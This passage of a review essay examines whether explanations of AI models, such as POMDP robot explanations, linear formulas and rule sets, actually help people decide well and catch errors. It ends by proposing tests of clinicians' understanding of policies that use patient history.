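In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) did measure decisions, by pairing people with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for danger. Each of three missions required searching eight buildings. Before each building, the robot reported whether it was safe, and the person chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to search the whole town again.

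The robot used a POMDP to combine readings from a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone into a belief about danger. For roughly half of the participants, the robot was always right. For the rest, its camera was faulty and sometimes missed gunmen. The robot either gave its verdict alone or added one of three explanations: the readings of the chemical sensor and camera, the readings of all three sensors, or its confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The table shows the averages for the faulty robot. Participants rated their trust and felt understanding from 1 to 7.

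| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Trust in the robot's ability | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Useful explanations had a very large effect. The robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so a person who always followed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only the robot's verdict did worse than that, presumably because they had learned that it could be wrong but couldn't tell when. With three sensors, people could notice that the camera detected nothing while the microphone picked up a hostile conversation. With two, they might work out that the camera was unreliable but still not know whether anyone was inside.

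How well people felt they understood the robot was a poor guide to these differences. In the first round of the study, explanations with two sensors made people feel they understood the robot better but did not significantly improve their decisions. People who heard only the robot's confidence felt they understood how it made decisions about as well as those who heard three readings, although a confidence percentage does not explain how the robot works. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, because people who heard only the confidence could not have known that the camera needed repair.

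A companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), analyses data from 140 people, apparently drawn from the same study. Participants who heard only the robot's verdicts, without explanations, rated their understanding at 5.82 for the perfect robot and 3.66 for the faulty one. They seem to have felt that they understood a robot when it was right. Across all participants, self-rated understanding had a correlation of 0.71 with trust but only 0.18 with mission success. The clinician surveys also relied on self-rated understanding.

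One weakness is that people dropped out only in the groups that received explanations. With the faulty robot, 19 of the 25 people assigned to hear its confidence stayed, as did 18 of the 25 assigned to hear about three sensors. But even if everyone who left had failed every mission, those groups would have succeeded in about 74% and 67% of missions, still well above 52%.

It is less clear how far the result applies to doctors who read a model of past decisions. The participants were online workers, and only one was on active military service. The robot also explained its belief about the building in front of it, so participants did not have to follow a memory through a long history. Still, showing someone a belief can improve their decisions even if it doesn't reveal where the belief came from. That may be enough for a doctor treating a patient, but an auditor needs to find the source of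 an error, such as a broken camera.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that being able to predict a model's output does not guarantee that people will notice its mistakes. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear formula. The formula had either two features or eight, and only some people saw its coefficients. Its predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

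In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow its good predictions more closely than others did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting the two bad predictions. The mistake came from the number of bathrooms, which was one of the two features shown in the short formula.

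The later experiments suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before being shown the model. In a later unplanned analysis, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output, following the model and estimating prices.

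Doctors know far more about patients than most people know about Manhattan apartments, so they might notice what these participants missed. But the apartment formula had at most eight coefficients and did not use past observations, whereas the logistic regression for sepsis in the comparison by Matsson and colleagues has about 950 coefficients. Unusual patients, such as one with a single important event years ago, are also those for whom a doctor most needs to overrule the model.

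### What makes a rule hard to use?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a set of rules get in people's way. They invented aliens who needed recipes or medicines, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and wrote the rules by hand. Participants had three kinds of task:

- Simulation: given the rules and the alien's symptoms, work out what the system would recommend.
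- Verification: check whether a recommendation fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether changing one symptom would make a recommendation right or wrong.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often a term was repeated, and the use of newly defined concepts. A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions, and later rules refer to that name. These concepts affected performance more than repetition did in all three tasks, for both recipes and medicines.

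This result is relevant to memory because every memory state is a newly defined concept. To use the three-test clinic's rule, a reader has to learn what "last positive two visits ago" means and remember it while applying the rest of the rule. If the result carries over, readers may find it easier to follow an arthritis tree that repeats the same question under every drug than to learn one extra memory state. The aliens had no history, though, so the experiment did not test concepts whose value changes from visit to visit.

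### Why counting nodes is not enough

Studies with people are slow, and researchers often use something they can count instead. Saulières classifies a policy as inherently understandable if it is "interpretable by its form". The 54 works in that class include 20 hierarchical policies, 12 sets of rules and 10 decision trees. None had to pass a test with readers to be included. Azeem and colleagues use a tree's size as a practical stand-in for how easy it is to explain.

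Size is a reasonable guide to interpretability at the extremes. Lage and colleagues observe that a tree with five nodes is more interpretable than one with 5,000, but that it is unclear whether designers should aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths. They also cite studies in which people sometimes understood larger models more easily, and one in which people needed a complete explanation to understand a system accurately.

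The size of a policy with memory also doesn't measure how much work it takes to follow, because the reader has to use the same model repeatedly. Suppose a tree has three questions on each path, and the leaf reached at one visit affects the questions at the next. To check a decision at the fifth visit from the beginning, a reader has to answer 15 questions. If the reader gets each one right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of reaching the right answer falls from 86% for one visit to 46% for five.

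A model's size also doesn't show whether its steps add up to something a person would recognise. Azeem and colleagues accept size as a guide to how understandable each part of a policy is, but doubt that it is enough for the whole policy when behaviour changes over time. In one of their examples, someone still had to work out by hand that a complete set of rules amounted to going in circles. In their case studies, they asked whether a reader reached an "aha" moment instead of relying on the numbers, and they admit that this test is subjective.

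Sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are nonzero, can make a model look simpler than it is. In Contextualized Policy Recovery, a rule can have a single coefficient because the opaque network has put its whole prediction into the intercept.

More elaborate scores can have the same weakness. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes three for healthcare models. One rates transparency partly by the number of parameters, layers and attention heads (components that relate one part of the input to another). Another rewards a model whose most important features are the ones clinical experts expect. That makes sense for diagnosing iron deficiency, but a model of doctors' habits would score lower for exposing an unexpected habit, which is what an auditor wants to find. The third rewards similar explanations for similar patients. But two patients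 with the same measurements today may have very different histories, and a model that uses memory well should then explain its predictions for them differently.

### What should a test ask of an expert?

One option is to ask experts to judge a model's recommendations. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a model that plans successive treatments for brain tumours. In 40 cases, experts compared its plan with the recorded treatment, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equivalent. This is a sensible test of the plans, but it doesn't show whether experts understand the model, because a doctor could approve every plan without knowing how the model uses a patient's history.

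A test of understanding should make the expert use the memory. The three tasks of Lage and colleagues adapt easily if the questions are about earlier visits. Suppose a patient of the three-test clinic had a positive result in January and negative ones in February, March and April. A doctor who has studied the model should be able to answer these questions:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
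| Does the clinic treat the patient in March? | Yes, because January's test is one of the last three. |
| Does it treat the patient in April? | No |
| Would a positive result in February have changed April's decision? | Yes |
| Would a negative result in January have changed April's decision? | No |

Someone who looked only at the latest result would get the first and third wrong. The choice of cases matters just as much with real records. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis rarely changed treatment, so a rheumatologist could score 89% by always answering "the same drug". The test should therefore include many visits where the treatment changed. It should also include cases where the model departs from good practice, because otherwise experts can answer from their medical training and ignore the model.

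Experts' ability to find faults needs to be tested separately, since people who could predict the apartment model still missed its mistakes. Researchers could plant a fault, such as a memory that drops a positive test result one visit too early, and measure how many experts find it and how long they take. Simulated doctors would be useful for testing auditors because researchers know the doctors' true beliefs. An auditor could study models of two doctors who both stop after two negative results, and say which doctor overrates the test and which needs less confidence to stop.

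The comparison group should see the same predictions without the model's workings, as in the apartment experiments, and another group should get an RNN with the best available post-hoc explanation. Experts should record their own decision before they see the model's. A study needs nearly 60 independent answers per group to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards. Nine clinicians answering one question each are too few, though a small panel could come closer if each member judged many cases.

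The most demanding case would be one where the model's memory omits relevant information. For example, a model that cannot remember drug reactions might recommend a drug that caused a severe reaction in the patient ten years ago. The expert, given the full record and the model, would have to decide whether to follow the recommendation.
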